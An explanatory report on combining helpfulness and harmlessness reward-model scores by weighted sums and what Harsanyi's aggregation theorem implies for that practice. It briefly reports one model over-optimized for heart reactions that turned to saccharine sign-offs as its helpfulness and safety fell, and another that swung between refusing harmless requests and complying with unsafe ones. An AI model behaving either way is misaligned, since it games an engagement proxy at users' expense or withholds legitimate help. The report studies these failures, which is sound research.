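# What Harsanyi's theorem does and does not show about weighted sums of reward-model scores

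## What is a weighted sum of reward-model scores?

A weighted sum of reward-model scores is a number that grades a language model's response in several respects at once. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Developers usually want responses that are both helpful and harmless, so they can train a separate reward model for each objective, multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results. They then train the language model to produce responses with a high total. This technique is also called linear scalarization. Its supporters sometimes cite a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Whether the theorem supports the technique depends on what the scores measure, which depends on where they come from.

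### From comparisons to scores

Nobody has a rule that picks the more helpful of any two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the method it is named after to problems like this, where people can recognise what they want but cannot easily specify it. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They sample two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. They repeat this over many prompts. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose training became the template for later work, used a reward model trained on about 33,000 prompts.

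The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number in place of the next word. Since the annotators supply only choices, the developers need an assumption that links choices to numbers. Most of them take it from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden strength, a positive number, and that the chance of one response winning a comparison is its own strength divided by the strengths of both added together. A response three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four. If the strength of a response y is the exponential of its score r(y), the chance that an annotator chooses y over another response y' is

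P(y over y') = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y')))).

The log-odds of the choice equal the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 means an even chance, a difference of 1 means a 73 percent chance that the higher-scoring response is chosen, and a difference of 3 means a 95 percent chance.

Training fits the scores to the annotators' choices. For each comparison in the data, the training program uses the formula and the current scores to compute the probability of the choice the annotator made. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. The program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss, which pushes the scores of chosen responses up relative to those of rejected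 ones.

Only differences between scores enter the formula. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this kind of training, used one reward model to score several datasets of chosen and rejected responses. In the dataset with by far the longest responses, both responses in each pair had high positive scores. A high score alone therefore does not indicate that annotators liked a response. The unit of the score depends on how random the annotators' choices are.

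### Several objectives, one total

An annotator who looks for the more helpful of two responses may choose a detailed answer to a dangerous request. An annotator who looks for the less harmful one may choose the refusal. Developers can put both kinds of comparison into the training data of a single reward model, a design that *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) examines. They can also train two reward models, with scores r1 and r2, and combine the scores afterwards:

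R(y) = w1 r1(y) + w2 r2(y).

The weights w1 and w2 are numbers that the developers pick. The language model in training, which the field calls the policy, then learns to maximise

expected R − β × (drift from the reference model).

The first term is the average total over the responses that the policy produces. Most of this training uses policy-gradient algorithms, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats expected reward as the common objective of all those it surveys. The second term penalizes drift from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, one divides each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, takes the logarithm, and averages over the responses that the policy produces.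 The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a policy can learn to produce odd text that scores well, because a reward model only approximates what people want.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes summing as the general approach to training with more than one reward, and says it is common practice to give the rewards different weights. Two pipelines from 2025 show how this is done at scale, and both are more complicated than the formula.

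Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at Meta with three reward models. The helpfulness model is a Bradley–Terry model, and the safety model also learned from pairs that expert annotators had compared. The third model estimates the probability that a user will react to a response with a heart emoji, and it learned from yes-or-no labels instead of comparisons. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. With the hearts weight at 0.3, heart reactions in a live test rose by 28 percent, while the helpfulness and safety scores fell. Too much training on hearts also made the model keep signing off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the weights balance three tasks across the training run, and no single response receives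 a weighted sum of all three scores.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a training pipeline whose final stage adds rewards within a single response. For a general query, the reward is the score from a reward model, plus a reward for correct format, plus the share of words in the intended language. The reward model is either a helpfulness model, trained on 66,000 pairs that another language model had judged, or a safety model, trained on responses individually labelled safe or unsafe. The query's dataset determines which model applies, so no sum includes both a helpfulness score and a safety score.

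They do appear together in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026), a smaller experiment. Its objective is w1 times a helpfulness term plus (1 − w1) times a harmlessness term, both based on Bradley–Terry reward models, and the experimenters vary w1 to trace the trade-off. Each term is more complicated than an average score because it concerns the best of four sampled responses. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) combines four terms: safety, helpfulness, a deduction for refusing harmless requests and a bonus for asking few clarifying questions. A language model acting as judge scores safety and helpfulness. When the weight on safety was about the same as the weight on the refusal deduction, the trained model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. Giving safety a much larger weight fixed this.

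Developers can also combine rewards in other ways. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists several methods for turning many rewards into one number, including fixed weights, weights that change during training, and formulas that are not sums. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a response with truly unsafe content scores zero no matter how helpful it is. A weighted sum with a positive weight on helpfulness would not guarantee this.

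### Scales, lotteries and utility

Whether it makes sense to add two numbers depends on the scales they come from. Suppose a diary records only that Monday was cold, Tuesday mild and Wednesday hot. We could number the days 1, 2 and 3, or equally well 1, 2 and 50, because the diary gives only their order from coldest to hottest. A scale that represents only order is called an **ordinal scale**.

A Celsius thermometer gives more information. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees is twice the rise from 20 to 25, and this is also true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. On an **interval scale** such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, ratios of differences are meaningful, but the unit and the zero point are arbitrary.

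Even when two thermometers are accurate, adding their readings requires knowing how a degree on one compares with a degree on the other. Suppose a change to a heating system warms one room by 5 degrees and cools another by 8, and the owner wants to know whether the total has gone up or down. If both thermometers show Celsius, the total has fallen by 3. If the second one shows Fahrenheit, its 8 degrees are only about 4.4 in Celsius, and the total has risen by about 0.6. **Unit comparability** holds when a difference of one on the first scale equals a difference of one on the second. The zero points do not matter here, because moving either of them changes the totals before and after by the same amount.

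Economists have an interval scale for preferences, and Harsanyi's theorem relies on it. A **lottery**, in their sense, is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, for example a 70 percent chance of a week by the sea and a 30 percent chance of a week ill in bed. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's ranking of lotteries meets four conditions, there are numbers for the outcomes such that one lottery ranks above another exactly when its expected number is higher. These numbers are **von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities**, or vNM utilities for short. The conditions are:

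- completeness: the ranking covers every pair of lotteries;
- transitivity: the ranking does not run in circles;
- continuity: if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it;
- independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both sides of a comparison does not change the result.

The proof also gives a way to find the numbers. Let the best outcome, the week by the sea, have utility 1 and the worst, the week ill in bed, have utility 0. Now consider a gamble between these two outcomes. The utility of an ordinary week at home is the probability of the seaside week at which the person is indifferent between the gamble and staying at home for certain. If that probability is 0.7, the week at home has utility 0.7. Using 20 and 90 instead of 0 and 1 would describe the same ranking of lotteries, so the unit and zero point of a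 vNM utility are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale. Two people's rankings of lotteries also don't determine how the units of their utilities compare.

A trained policy is also a lottery, because it produces each possible response to a prompt with some probability. Expected R is the average of R over those responses, weighted by their probabilities.

### Three responses to one prompt

The rest of this report uses one small example. A user asks how to open a locked door without the key. Response A gives full instructions for picking the lock. Response B explains in general terms how such locks work and how to find a locksmith. Response C politely declines. Two Bradley–Terry reward models, one for each objective, give the responses the invented scores below. Both weights are 1.

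| Response | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |

B has the highest total, although it scores highest on neither objective. Its total is also higher than the expected total of any mixture of A and C. For example, a policy that gave A half the time and C half the time would have an expected total of 2.0.

The gap between two scores in the same column predicts how often annotators will choose one response over the other. On helpfulness, A is 2 points ahead of C, and 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) is 0.88, so annotators looking for the more helpful response should choose A over C 88 percent of the time. A is 0.8 points ahead of B, so they should choose A over B 69 percent of the time. On harmlessness, C is 2 points ahead of A and 1.1 points ahead of B, so annotators looking for the less harmful response should choose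 C over A 88 percent of the time and C over B about 75 percent of the time.

B leads by only 0.1 in the last column, and the effect of that lead on training depends on β. For a single prompt, the policy that best balances reward against drift gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(R/β). If the reference model produces A, B and C equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy produces B 58 percent of the time and each of the others 21 percent. If β is 1, it produces B 36 percent of the time, barely more than the reference model's one third. The result of training therefore depends on the size of the lead as well as the order of the totals.

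It is harder to say what B's lead of 0.1 measures. A gap between two helpfulness scores is the log-odds that an annotator comparing the responses for helpfulness would choose one over the other, and a gap between two harmlessness scores is the equivalent for harmlessness. No annotator made the comparison in the last column, so the 0.1 is not the log-odds of any choice in the training data. It is even less clear what B's total measures. The total is 2.1, the sum of 1.2 from one column and 0.9 from the other, but adding 5 to every harmlessness score would raise it to 7.1 without changing B's lead or any prediction about annotators.

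## What does Harsanyi's theorem prove?

Harsanyi's theorem proves that, under three conditions, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955), which contains the theorem, opens by recounting how earlier economists had treated social welfare as a sum of individual utilities, which they thought they could measure and compare by intuition. Followers of Vilfredo Pareto discredited that idea. Abram Bergson then recommended a social welfare function of any mathematical form, which people could choose according to their own ethical judgments. Under its three conditions, Harsanyi's theorem limits that choice to weighted sums.

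### The premises and the conclusion

The theorem concerns a group of n people and an observer who ranks options on behalf of the group. The options are lotteries. There are three premises:

- each person's ranking of the lotteries meets the four vNM conditions;
- the observer's ranking meets them too;
- Pareto indifference holds: whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer.

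Since all these rankings meet the vNM conditions, each of them has vNM utilities. Choose any vNM utilities v1, ..., vn for the people and any vNM utility v for the observer. Then there are numbers a1, ..., an and b such that, for every lottery,

v = a1 v1 + a2 v2 + ... + an vn + b.

The numbers a1, ..., an are the weights. The constant b shifts every lottery's total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) note in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem* that the converse also holds, so an observer whose utility has this form always satisfies Pareto indifference.

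All three premises are about rankings, so the observer need not have added up anyone's utilities or even thought in numbers. Harsanyi's theorem, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, is a **representation theorem**, which is a proof that any ranking that meets stated conditions can be described by numbers of a stated form. Amartya Sen and John Weymark challenged Harsanyi on the separate question of whether these numbers are also amounts of welfare.

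### Reading the weights off a ranking

Suppose a theatre may give away some tickets. In outcome x Ann gets a ticket, in outcome y Bob gets one, and in outcome z neither does. Ann and Bob each care only about their own ticket. The observer prefers both x and y to z, and is indifferent between y for certain and a coin flip between x and z.

| Outcome | Ann's utility v1 | Bob's utility v2 | Observer's utility v |
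|---|---|---|---|
| x: Ann gets a ticket | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| y: Bob gets a ticket | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z: neither does | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from the others and the observer's indifference. By the theorem, v is a1 + b for x, a2 + b for y and b for z. The coin flip has an expected utility of ½(a1 + b) + ½b, which must equal a2 + b. So the weight a1 is twice the weight a2. Setting b to 0 and a2 to 1 gives the numbers in the table.

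The ratio comes entirely from the observer's ranking. A different observer might be indifferent between y for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of x and a 90 percent chance of z, and for that observer the ratio would be 10 to 1. Both observers meet every premise, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one ratio to the other. The weights only describe a ranking the observer already has, so someone who does not yet know how to rank Ann's ticket against Bob's cannot use the theorem to find out.

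With only these three outcomes, Pareto indifference does not rule out any ranking that meets the vNM conditions. Ann's expected utility is the probability of x and Bob's is the probability of y, so they are both indifferent between two lotteries only if the lotteries are identical. Even an observer who ranked z highest would have a utility of the form a1 v1 + a2 v2 + b, with negative weights.

The weights also depend on the units of the utilities, so a ratio of weights has no meaning until we know those units. Bob's vNM utilities for the three outcomes could just as well be 0, 10 and 0. The observer's utility is then 2 times Ann's plus 0.1 times Bob's, and the ratio of the weights is 20 : 1. Nobody's ranking has changed, including the observer's. But if someone multiplied Bob's utilities by 10 and kept the weights at 2 and 1, the totals would be 2, 10 and 0, and y would rank above x.

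This is also true of equal weights. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out that one can build the weights into the utility scales, because the unit of each scale is arbitrary. If Ann's ticket has a utility of 2 for her and Bob's has a utility of 1 for him, the observer in the table ranks lotteries by an unweighted sum. The same observer can therefore truthfully claim to give Ann twice as much weight as Bob, or the same weight.

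Definite weights require more than Harsanyi's premises. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) start from his theorem and add axioms, one of which requires the overall ranking to stay the same if people swap preferences. Their axioms lead to an equal-weight sum in which each person's utility runs from 0 for the worst alternative to 1 for the best. Under that rule, x and y tie. The observer in the table meets all of Harsanyi's premises but does not follow the rule.

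Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe three positions on whether the theorem involves comparing one person's utility with another's. John Broome held that the theorem assumes such comparisons are possible, Richard Jeffrey held that it implies them, and Jacob Nebel has argued that it does neither. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Nebel. On their account, the weights convert each person's utility into the observer's moral utility, and the observer adds up the amounts of moral utility. The example fits this reading, since the weight of 2 is a conversion rate from Ann's scale to the observer's and changes whenever either scale does.

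### Why the utilities have to add up

Pareto indifference begins to matter when there is a fourth outcome, w, in which Ann and Bob both get tickets and each has a utility of 1. Nothing so far determines how good the observer thinks w is. She might assign it a utility of 3, or much less if she sees little point in a second ticket.

Suppose one coin flip is between w and z, so that either Ann and Bob both get tickets or neither does, and another is between x and y, so that exactly one of them gets a ticket. Each person has a half chance of a ticket in either flip, so both are indifferent between the flips, and Pareto indifference requires the observer to be indifferent too. So v(w) + v(z) = v(x) + v(y), and v(w) must be 2 + 1 − 0 = 3. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk base their informal derivation of the theorem on a similar comparison. An observer who cared about Ann and Bob being treated alike might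 prefer the flip between w and z, but that preference would violate Pareto indifference.

The general proof extends this idea to any number of people and outcomes. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) give a short, four-step version in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*.

1. Describe each lottery p by a list of everyone's expected utilities, V(p) = (v1(p), ..., vn(p)). For the coin flip between x and y, the list is (½, ½).
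2. If two lotteries have the same list, every person is indifferent between them. By Pareto indifference the observer is too, so the two lotteries have the same v. The list therefore determines the observer's utility, and we can write v(p) = F(V(p)) for some function F.
3. Mix two lotteries p and q, with probability t of p and 1 − t of q. Everyone's expected utility for the mixture is t times their utility for p plus 1 − t times their utility for q, and the same is true of the observer. It follows that F(tV(p) + (1 − t)V(q)) = tF(V(p)) + (1 − t)F(V(q)).
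4. Because people can mix any two lotteries, the lists form a convex set, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. On such a set, a function that satisfies the equation in step 3 must be affine: a weighted sum plus a constant.

In the ticket example with all four outcomes, the lists fill a square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). By step 3, F changes at a constant rate along any straight line in the square, so its graph is a flat, tilted surface. Its slopes in Ann's and Bob's directions are the weights, 2 and 1. Coulhon and Mongin prove step 4 in general by moving the origin to a point inside the set, showing that the shifted function is linear, and extending it to the whole space.

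Step 3 assumes that the observer's own ranking meets the vNM conditions. An observer could instead rank lotteries by the lower of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities. This ranking satisfies Pareto indifference because it depends only on those two expected utilities. But x and y both have the value 0, while a coin flip between them has the value ½. This violates the independence condition, which implies that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as either of them. The theorem therefore does not apply to this observer, and no weighted sum describes her ranking.

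The mathematics does not depend on what the utilities describe. In *A note on affine aggregation*, De Meyer and Mongin (1995) proved that if the joint values of any set of functions form a convex set, and a Pareto-like condition links one of the functions to the others, that function must be affine in the others. They applied the result to decision theory as well as to social choice. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) showed that if an observer nearly satisfies the Pareto conditions, her utility is still close to a weighted sum.

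Harsanyi's theorem holds, but his own proofs of it had problems. Coulhon and Mongin describe his 1955 argument as lacking definiteness and identify a mistake in his 1977 version. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, his proof also needs an assumption that he did not state until 1992, roughly that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. The example with only x, y and z violates this assumption because it has no outcome in which both people get tickets. The theorem still holds there, and later proofs such as Coulhon and Mongin's do not need the assumption.

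### Positive weights and unique weights

Pareto indifference allows zero and negative weights. An observer who ranks every pair of lotteries in the opposite order to Ann satisfies the condition, because the observer is indifferent whenever Ann is. The observer's utility can be written as a weighted sum with a weight of −1 on Ann's utility and 0 on Bob's.

A stronger condition, **strong Pareto**, excludes observers like this one. It has two parts. If everyone ranks one lottery at least as high as another, the observer does too. If, in addition, at least one person ranks it strictly higher, so does the observer. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, reports that under this condition one can always choose weights that are all positive. With only the first part, one can choose weights that are all zero or more.

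The word "choose" matters because the same ranking may have many sets of weights. Suppose that Cara and Dan have opposite preferences, with utilities v1 and v2 = −v1, and the observer always agrees with Cara. Strong Pareto holds, since Cara and Dan never both prefer the same lottery. The obvious weights are 1 for Cara and 0 for Dan. But 2v1 + v2 also equals v1, so weights of 2 and 1 describe the observer equally well, as do weights of 101 and 100. Both weights are positive in these last two pairs, even though Dan never gets his way. Coulhon and Mongin believed in 1989 that in some examples at least one weight must be zero or negative even under strong Pareto. Mongin's 1994 account, which draws on work by Peter Fishburn and by Weymark, contradicts this.

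Once we have chosen the utilities, the weights are unique if and only if the individual utilities are **affinely independent**, which means that no person's utility equals a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Ann's and Bob's utilities are affinely independent. Suppose we add Eve, a friend of both, who gains 1 unit of utility for each of them who gets a ticket, so that v3 = v1 + v2. The observer's ranking then does not determine Bob's weight, even with every unit fixed, because the observer's utility, 2v1 + v2, also equals v1 + v3, which puts no weight on Bob, and 1.5v1 + 0.5v2 + 0.5v3, which puts positive weight on all three.

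Coulhon and Mongin showed that affine independence holds exactly when, for each person, there is a pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent and that person is not. Part of their proof applies Harsanyi's theorem a second time. Suppose there is no such pair for Eve. Then Eve is indifferent whenever everyone else is. This is Pareto indifference with Eve as the observer, so her utility must be a weighted sum of the others' utilities plus a constant.

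With m outcomes, at most m − 1 people can have affinely independent utilities, so with three outcomes the limit is two people. In a large group that ranks lotteries over only a few outcomes, the weights are never unique.

### The same weights for different preferences

The theorem applies to one set of individual rankings and one observer's ranking at a time. If Bob loses interest in the theatre and the observer revises her ranking, the theorem guarantees that some weights describe the new situation, but they may be unrelated to the old ones. Sen raised this objection in 1986, as Mongin recounts. Utilitarians want weights that do not depend on which utilities they are adding, and the classical utilitarians wanted them to be equal.

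Mongin answered this objection with a version of the theorem in which the observer has a rule instead of a single ranking. The rule produces a ranking of lotteries from any profile, which is a list of vNM utility functions, one for each person. Mongin assumed that every ranking the rule produces meets the vNM conditions, that Pareto indifference holds for every profile, and that the ranking of any two lotteries depends only on people's utilities for those two. He proved that if there are at least three outcomes, the same weights work for every profile. These weights are unique except that they can all be multiplied by the same positive number. If strong Pareto also holds, and the ranking stays the same when people exchange utility functions, the weights are positive and equal.

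Harsanyi also argued for equal weights with his impartial observer theorem of 1953, which readers sometimes confuse with the aggregation theorem. In it, an observer imagines having an equal chance of being each person, with that person's tastes, and ranks the options by what she would then prefer. The weights are equal because she has the same chance of being each person.

If a rule uses the same weights for every profile, its ranking can depend on the units of the utilities. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) studied the case where everyone's preferences stay fixed and only the vNM utilities that represent them vary. They assumed that the observer's ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those options, whatever scales are used. The weights then stay the same through every change of scale. With the weights fixed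 at 2 and 1, as in the ticket example, multiplying Bob's utilities by 10 moves y above x, although his preferences have not changed. Such a rule is sensible only if a larger unit for Bob represents some fact about him that his preferences among lotteries do not reveal.

Mongin showed that the observer's rankings satisfy independence if and only if they stay the same whenever we multiply everyone's utilities by one common positive number and add a separate constant to each person's. The two conditions are connected because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks everyone's utilities by the same factor and adds an amount that depends on how each person values the third lottery. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, call this kind of measurement cardinal unit comparability. Utilities are on interval scales, and one can compare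 Ann's gain with Bob's loss, but not how well off the two are overall.

If a rule needs no common unit of utility, multiplying one person's utilities by 10 never changes the observer's ranking. Mongin proved that if such a rule also satisfies strong Pareto and ranks any two lotteries using only people's utilities for those two, it is a dictatorship, in which the observer adopts all the strict preferences of one particular person. To see why in the case of a weighted sum, suppose that Ann prefers x to y, Bob prefers y to x, and both have positive weights. Multiplying Bob's utilities by a large enough number makes the observer rank y above x, and doing the same to Ann's makes the observer rank x above y. The ranking can stay the same under both changes only if one of the two weights is zero.

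## Why did Sen and Weymark deny that the theorem is about welfare?

Sen and Weymark accepted that Harsanyi's theorem is true but denied that it supports utilitarianism, because none of its premises connects vNM utility to welfare. Utilitarianism here is the view that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total welfare. To get from a weighted sum of vNM utilities to utilitarianism, Harsanyi also needed each person's vNM utility to measure how well that person's life goes. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe this as a technical objection about vNM theory, distinct from the classical ethical objections to utilitarianism. A convinced utilitarian could therefore agree with Sen and Weymark.

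### Sen's objection

The dispute started over inequality. Some economists held that social welfare depends on both the total of individual welfare and how evenly it is distributed, so it is a non-linear function of individual welfare. Harsanyi attacked this view in 1975, citing his theorem and defending the vNM conditions as requirements of rationality. He concluded that social welfare must be a linear function of individual welfare.

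In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), Sen first doubted that society's ranking should meet the independence condition, since people may care about the fairness of a procedure as well as its outcome. He then accepted, for the sake of argument, that everyone's ranking, including society's, meets the vNM conditions, and agreed that society's vNM utilities are then a linear combination of individual ones. He called these numbers V-values and accepted that they are important for predicting choices under uncertainty. But someone who describes social welfare as a non-linear function of individual welfare need not be talking about V-values.

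Sen illustrated this with an imaginary conversation about two states, x and y, of a two-person society. One speaker says how well off each person would be in each state, on a scale from 0 to 10. He later gives V-values for the same four positions.

| Position | Welfare | V-value |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 in x | 2 | 4 |
| Person 2 in x | 5 | 7 |
| Total for x | 7 | 11 |
| Person 1 in y | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 in y | 10 | 10 |
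| Total for y | 10 | 10 |

The speaker recommends x, although y has more total welfare. But his recommendation agrees with the V-values, which add up to 11 for x and 10 for y. Sen's explanation is that the V-values already include the speaker's attitude to distribution. They are higher than the welfare numbers for the two middling positions, which favours x, where both people are in the middle.

The speaker also jokes that his choices meet the vNM conditions on Sundays but not on Saturdays. His welfare numbers are the same on both days, so they cannot come from the vNM conditions. When the other speaker asks what the numbers mean, he answers that they reflect his own view, reached by introspection, of people's welfare levels and the gaps between them.

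These V-values describe one person's hypothetical choices about whose position to occupy, so the conversation fits Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem better than the aggregation theorem, in which each person has a separate ranking. But the objection applies to both, since the utilities in either theorem only represent a ranking of lotteries. Sen added that nobody can settle whether utilitarianism is right by defining utilities so that "the only operation they are good for is addition". He thought an axiomatic defence of utilitarianism would have more content if its starting assumptions were less close to utilitarianism itself.

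Sen later put the objection more strongly, writing in his 1977 reply to Harsanyi, *Non-Linear Social Welfare Functions*, that the theorem yields "only linearity" and not utilitarianism as such. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote this remark and one from 1986, in which Sen objected that Harsanyi had no independent concept of individual utility. In Sen's view, Harsanyi's result asserts much less than classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham did when they claimed that social welfare is the sum of something they could describe before adding it up.

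### An example with square roots

Suppose that welfare does have its own scale, on which one unit for Ann equals one unit for Bob. Suppose also that each of them ranks lotteries by the expected square root of their own welfare. These rankings meet the vNM conditions, and each person's vNM utility is the square root of their welfare. Ann is indifferent between a welfare of 4 for certain and a coin flip between 16 and 0, because both have an expected utility of 2. The coin flip has an expected welfare of 8, so Ann is cautious about her own welfare.

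Now take an observer who satisfies Harsanyi's premises and gives the two utilities equal weight.

| Ann's and Bob's welfare | Total welfare | Sum of vNM utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 4.47 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 |

The observer ranks (5, 5) above (16, 0), although (5, 5) contains 6 fewer units of welfare. She is also indifferent between (16, 0) and (4, 4), although (16, 0) contains twice as much welfare.

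We can reach the same ranking from Harsanyi's premises without adding any utilities.

1. Consider a coin flip between (16, 0) and (0, 16). Ann and Bob each face an even chance of 16 or 0, which they find exactly as good as 4 for certain. By Pareto indifference, the observer is indifferent between the coin flip and (4, 4).
2. This observer treats Ann and Bob alike, so she is indifferent between (16, 0) and (0, 16). By independence, a coin flip between them is exactly as good as either one.
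3. It follows that (16, 0) is exactly as good as (4, 4). Both people prefer (5, 5) to (4, 4), so under strong Pareto (5, 5) ranks above (16, 0).

Because Ann and Bob are cautious about risks to their own welfare, the observer is averse to inequality between them. A prioritarian, who holds that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the person is, could accept this ranking. Prioritarians add up a concave function of welfare, such as the square root, which rises more and more slowly as welfare increases. The observer therefore follows a prioritarian rule on the welfare scale, though someone who saw only the vNM utilities might take her for a utilitarian.

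No positive weights on the vNM utilities would reproduce the ranking by total welfare. That ranking places both (16, 0) and (0, 16) above (5, 5). With weights a1 and a2, this requires 4a1 and 4a2 each to exceed 2.236(a1 + a2). Adding these requirements gives 4(a1 + a2) > 4.472(a1 + a2), which is impossible. Weights can correct for a difference in units, but here the welfare and vNM scales differ in **curvature**, because one is an increasing but non-linear function of the other.

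### Weymark's version

The example assumes that welfare has its own scale. Weymark's argument in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991) does not depend on this assumption. The vNM conditions concern only a ranking, so any increasing function of a person's expected utilities represents that ranking equally well.

We can square Ann's expected utility for each lottery. A welfare of 4 for certain then has the value 4, a welfare of 5 for certain has the value 5, and the coin flip between 16 and 0 has the value 4. The squares put all lotteries in the same order as her expected utilities do, and for outcomes that are certain they equal her welfare. But the value of a lottery is no longer the average of the values of its outcomes, which for the coin flip would be 8. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that some numbers average in this way, but not that we must use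 them or that a measure of welfare must have this property.

If we relabel both people's utilities in this way, with u1 = v1² and u2 = v2², the observer's ranking of outcomes follows

√u1 + √u2.

This ranks (5, 5) above (16, 0), as before. The formula is still additive, since it sums one term for each person, but it is no longer linear. In general, if we replace each vNM utility vi with ui = fi(vi), where fi is any increasing function, the observer's ranking follows the sum of the inverse functions fi⁻¹(ui). We can also apply an increasing function to the total, which changes the observer's numbers but not her ranking. Fleurbaey and Mongin call this kind of formula additively separable. Weymark concluded that the linearity of a social welfare function is meaningless, because it depends entirely on the arbitrary decision to use vNM utilities.

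Fleurbaey and Mongin treat the two objections as related but distinct. Sen objects that the scale of welfare and the vNM scale may be different interval scales. Weymark objects that the vNM conditions alone do not justify choosing any particular interval scale, so his objection applies even if no separate scale of welfare exists. Weymark's objection also counts against Harsanyi's opponents, because if linearity is meaningless then non-linearity is too, and nobody can infer from the square roots in the relabelled formula that the observer dislikes inequality of welfare.

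Two chapters in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, continue the critique. In one, John Roemer argues that if we call the observer in the impartial observer theorem a utilitarian, we have to say that she makes people's vNM utilities comparable merely by multiplying each by a constant. He sees no reason why true welfare, if it exists, should be related to vNM utility so simply. He describes the error as "confusing a mathematical sum of vNM utilities with the substantive view of utilitarianism".

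In the other chapter, Charles Blackorby, David Donaldson and Weymark rework the aggregation theorem to start from utility functions instead of rankings, which allows comparisons between people. They count any increasing function of an expected utility as consistent with expected utility theory. Their results support weighted utilitarianism only if they allow just the expected utilities themselves and also assume that one person's gains are comparable with another's losses. They find no good reason in expected utility theory for this restriction. Comparable units alone do not answer the critique, because welfare could still be a curved function of expected utility.

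### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi replied in 1977 that Sen was only proposing a change of words. If individuals and society both follow the vNM conditions, on Sen's own account society should choose the policy that maximises a particular linear combination of vNM utilities, which Harsanyi regarded as acting like a good utilitarian. Sen would use vNM utilities to represent people's interests in the formula for choosing policies but refuse to call them measures of welfare. Harsanyi called this an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" and could not see what anyone would gain from it.

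He was right that the two sides agreed about the formula. Sen had already denied wanting to apply a non-linear function to vNM utilities, and had called the idea grotesque. In the square-root example, Sen and Harsanyi would agree that an observer who meets the premises and weights the two utilities equally must choose (5, 5) over (16, 0). They would disagree only about whether she is maximising total welfare.

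But that disagreement matters to someone who has not yet accepted the premises. Suppose a classical utilitarian believes in an independent scale of welfare and thinks (16, 0) is better because 16 is more than 10. In the example, she cannot hold this view and also satisfy both the vNM conditions and strong Pareto, so Harsanyi's theorem gives her a reason to doubt her utilitarianism or to reject one of his premises. It would be misleading to tell her that the theorem proves her view, even if we called vNM utility "welfare". Harsanyi's reply therefore works only if there is no independent scale of welfare.

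### Greaves's defence of Harsanyi

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), argues that there may be no independent measure of welfare against which to compare the curvature of vNM utility. She treats units as a separate problem. Even if the curvatures match, one unit of utility may be worth more welfare to Bob than to Ann, and an unweighted sum of utilities is then a weighted sum of welfare. Greaves accepts this objection, so she defends Harsanyi only on curvature and holds that the theorem supports weighted utilitarianism at most.

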